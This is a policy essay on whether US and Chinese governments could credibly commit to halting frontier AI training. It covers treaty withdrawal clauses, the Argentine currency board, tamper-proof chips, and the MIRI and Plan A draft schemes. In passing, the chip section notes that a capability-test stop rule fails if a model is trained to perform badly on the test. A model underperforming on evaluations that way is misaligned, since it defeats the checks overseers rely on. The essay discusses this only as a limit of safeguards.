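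A treaty that only selected which governments signed, without changing their behavior, would still be useful to State B if it selected well. Suppose B thinks State A's government is equally likely to be patient, valuing continued development at 2, or eager, valuing it at 6. In the two-state model, a patient government halts 80% of the time and an eager one 40%, so B estimates a 60% chance that A will halt. B needs 75% to halt too, so it races. If only patient governments sign the treaty, A's signature raises B's estimate to 80%. But if more than one in seven eager governments would also sign, the estimate stays below 75%. A treaty that is easy to sign and easy to leave would probably attract more than one in seven.

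### Argentina's currency board

In 1991, two years after prices had risen more than thirtyfold in a single year, Argentina made a commitment that was very hard to leave. The Convertibility Law fixed the currency to the dollar, at one peso to the dollar from 1992, and required the central bank to sell dollars at that rate. The bank had to hold reserves at least equal to the money it had issued, though some could be the government's own dollar bonds. It could no longer simply print pesos to pay the government's bills. The arrangement was a looser version of what economists call a currency board.

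People had good reason to believe Argentina's promise to keep the peso's exchange rate with the dollar fixed. Only Congress could change the rate, and borrowers soon owed so much in dollars that a devaluation would ruin many who earned pesos, including the government. Inflation fell below 5% by 1994. The government kept the rate even when Mexico's devaluation set off a run on Argentine banks in 1995 and unemployment rose above 18%.

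The lack of flexibility later made the promise much harder to keep. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, devalued in January 1999, while the dollar was rising against European currencies. Argentina could neither devalue nor cut interest rates, so its exports could become cheaper only through falling wages and prices. A recession that had begun in 1998 continued. To reassure lenders, the government raised taxes and, in July 2001, cut many public wages and pensions by 13%, which deepened the slump. Lenders could see that voters would not put up with this forever, so they demanded higher interest.

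Argentina's government kept adding guarantees as people stopped believing them. In August 2001 Congress declared bank deposits untouchable. In December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. Riots followed, the president resigned, and his successor stopped paying the foreign debt. Congress ended the fixed rate of one peso to the dollar on 6 January 2002. By the middle of the year a dollar cost nearly four pesos, and output fell by about 11% in 2002.

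The earlier inflation example shows how doubt can lead a central bank to break a rule. Suppose the penalty for breaking a zero-inflation rule is 12. If people expect the bank to keep the rule, it would gain 9 by breaking it after a shock that lowers output by 4%, so it keeps the rule. If doubts lead people to expect 1% inflation, the gain after the same shock is 12.25, so the bank breaks the rule even though neither the law nor the penalty has changed.

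A rule is not credible if keeping it would do too much damage, however firmly a government has written it down. Argentina's dollar debts made its currency peg harder to abandon and probably delayed the peg's end by years, but they also made that end more destructive. A long halt could also become harder to sustain as outsiders caught up or industries waited for better models. State B would have to judge how much strain State A could bear in the fourth year, as well as how hard the treaty was to leave.

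### Domestic law, treaties and withdrawal

American practice makes a treaty harder to enter than to leave. Two-thirds of the Senate must consent before a president can ratify one, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Congress could write a halt into domestic law, so that leaving the treaty would not by itself let companies resume training. Or it could copy a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

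The ABM Treaty let either side leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has nearly the same clause and requires three months' notice. Since the departing state judges for itself whether the clause applies, the notice is the main protection for everyone else. That protection can be weak. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, suspended the announcement a day before it took effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

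If a halt treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars a party from leaving unless all the others agree or the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party can also withdraw, within narrow limits, if circumstances change fundamentally, and Finke thinks this might apply if a state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But a treaty with no exit would have the same weakness as Argentina's law. Finke expects states that can't leave to be more likely to cheat, and ranks the freedom to leave above ease of verification.

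Finke recommends four months' notice before withdrawal, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips, the members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. About seven in ten of 86 existing agreements require longer notice. Four months may be enough for the state that leaves, but B would want enough time to rebuild what it had given up, with inspectors in place until the last day of the notice period.

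### Reciprocity and inspection

A could promise to halt only as long as B does, and B could promise the same. Simmons's finding about regions suggests that such promises may reinforce each other, but each side has to find out quickly what the other is doing. In the two-state model, B holds back if it thinks the chance that A halts is at least l/(b − t + l), where b is 6. If B learns early that A has continued, it can resume its own work, which reduces l, its loss from holding back alone. If A learns early that B is racing, A can resume too, which reduces t, B's gain from exploiting the halt. The sizes of the reductions below are invented.

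| What inspectors catch early | l | t | Chance of a halt that B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| B racing | 9 | 1 | 64% |
| A continuing | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Either | 3 | 1 | 38% |

With full discretion, A halts 60% of the time, so inspectors who would catch A early if it didn't could be enough to make B hold back. This assumes that B can catch up once it resumes. If AI is speeding up AI research by then, a delay of a few months may leave B too far behind to catch up.

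### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

AI chips might be built to prevent a breach, which inspectors can only report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a training run stayed below some number of operations without revealing the exact number. It could also block any work that broke a set of rules. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

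How binding this is depends on who can change the ruleset. If the chip's owner can, the chip does not make the owner's promise more credible. States could instead share this power, so that A could not loosen the rule without B's signature. Petrie and colleagues also suggest designing chips to stop working unless they receive regular updates, perhaps every three months. That would keep their security current, but if every update needed both signatures, either state could shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign. A list of uses that no update may forbid would limit this danger.

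A state that finds a fixed ruleset too burdensome can also build other chips. Because AI chips typically last only a few years, Scher and colleagues propose tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment than on sales of chips.

The technology is not ready. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security, and the casing would have to resist tampering by a determined state. The chips would also be better at measuring computation than danger. A rule that stopped training when a model passed a capability test would fail if the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

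### Signals from a state that may soon dominate

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine a promise by the United States not to trample its rivals. Two obstacles to that promise would also affect a promise to halt. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. And a government may change its aims, or voters may replace it, before it has to keep the promise. In the two-state model, a penalty of 3.5 for continuing would make even an eager government halt 75% of the time. If AI raised the value of continuing from 6 to 10, the penalty would have to be 7.5 for the same result.

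Sunk costs are a poor signal that a government will honor a halt. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it dominates them, so it will accept any loss that a restrained one would. If keeping a rival calm were worth 3 to a restrained government and 5 to an aggressive one, the aggressive government could match any sacrifice the restrained one was willing to make. Public promises are somewhat better signals, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain, and a dominant United States might not care what other states thought.

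Patell and Guest find it more promising for a state to put up a deposit that it gets back, or can keep using, if it honors its commitment. For example, the United States could house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a deposit large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating may be more than any government would agree to, and an overwhelmingly powerful state might recover the chips by force.

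Making the forbidden act impossible would be better still, for instance with AI systems that refuse to help attack another country. Nobody can yet build such refusals reliably, and a rival would also have to rule out a second, secret system. For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more say over the use of force, though they expect none of these to be enough by itself.

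### Two draft schemes

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines these devices differently than the AI Futures Project's Plan A does.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agreement takes effect | The two governments agree to pause training |
| Verification | Chip registers, on-site inspectors, approval of medium-sized training runs | Licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, published algorithms |
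| Exit | "Supreme interests" clause with 12 months' notice | Each side can disable the other's computing power if the deal breaks down |

MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations from the start, rather than after a dangerous capability appears. That limit is about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

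Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need almost two years to reach the banned level. Like any fixed cap, this limit would have to keep falling, because the computation needed for a given capability has been dropping about threefold a year. At that rate, the permitted cluster would shrink to less than one chip after three years. This trend is a main reason the draft bans much AI research.

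Either side could request a surprise inspection, with access within 24 hours, but the Executive Council would have to agree by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so a suspected government could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues also let the council cap chip production so that no member can stockpile chips for a fast start after leaving, and they require a state to fulfil certain duties as it withdraws. They want the halt to last until development is safe, possibly for decades, and leave the exact conditions open.

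Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a recommendation. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, the countries first declare their computing facilities and pause new training, then negotiate at length, then let training resume on condition that frontier companies publish their algorithms. The pause from 2035 that Gan analysed would come later.

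Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a verification scheme in which each country moves its chips to licensed data centres, where the other's auditors check monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The United States could then be confident of having accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, it could still hide 15,000, enough to complete a training run at MIRI's limit in about 18 hours. A secret project using those chips would have trouble overtaking open development that used most of the others, but it would have no competition during a complete halt.

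Computing power would keep growing under Plan A, so if the deal collapsed, both countries could race with far more chips than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that someone who already puts the risk of extinction at 99% loses little if the race becomes a hundred times faster, but someone who puts it at 10% and expects slow progress without a deal could lose a lot.

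The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and its chips would stop working without encrypted messages from China. This extends the idea of depositing chips abroad to almost all of the country's computing power. Unlike the returning sanctions on Iran, it would not depend on other countries to enforce the penalty. It seems the part of either scheme that a government is least likely to accept, because China could threaten to withhold the messages in a dispute about something else, and a false alarm could cripple a whole industry.

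Readers who discussed *AI 2040* on LessWrong also considered what would happen if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments could then run it on a few hidden chips, and the deal would hold only if each feared the technology enough to refuse it whatever the other did.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Many in Washington think the risk from China makes any halt unwise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and gains most if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. It also objects that arms control relies on counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories and skilled people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected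 calls for a slowdown in September because he feared losing ground to China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI argued for competing with China while winning large Pentagon contracts. The argument may still be right, but the companies' financial interest in it is a reason to check it.

The argument is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues think such a halt might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that catching up would take longer, a year, because it believes much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan used this one-year estimate. The project would use the year for safety and security work, and speed up again if China came close to dominance.

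A verified halt by both countries would give China much less opportunity to speed up, and inspectors can count chips even if they cannot count AI. To last indefinitely, the halt would have to cover other countries too, since Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. But the National Institute for Public Policy is right that AI has far wider uses than a weapon, so governments would give up more by capping training than by capping warheads, and would be more tempted to break the cap.

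Even if the United States and China believed each other's promises, they would still argue about who gains. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. In the two-state model, Plan A raises b for China, but the other deal may push b below t, in which case no American promise would be enough.

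The two governments are not yet discussing anything like this. In August, China Focus's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* described them as further apart on AI governance than at any time in the past decade. The official dialogue they agreed to in September was a step forward, but its listed aims are modest, and Trump still opposed global rules in November.

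Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* suggests that Chinese leaders see AI as a means to other ends, mainly economic ones, and that artificial general intelligence is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers. China may therefore be less eager to exploit an American halt, but also less worried about the dangers a halt is meant to prevent. CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019 and published three reports on AI terms. Any treaty would need such shared definitions before inspectors could decide what counts as a training run.
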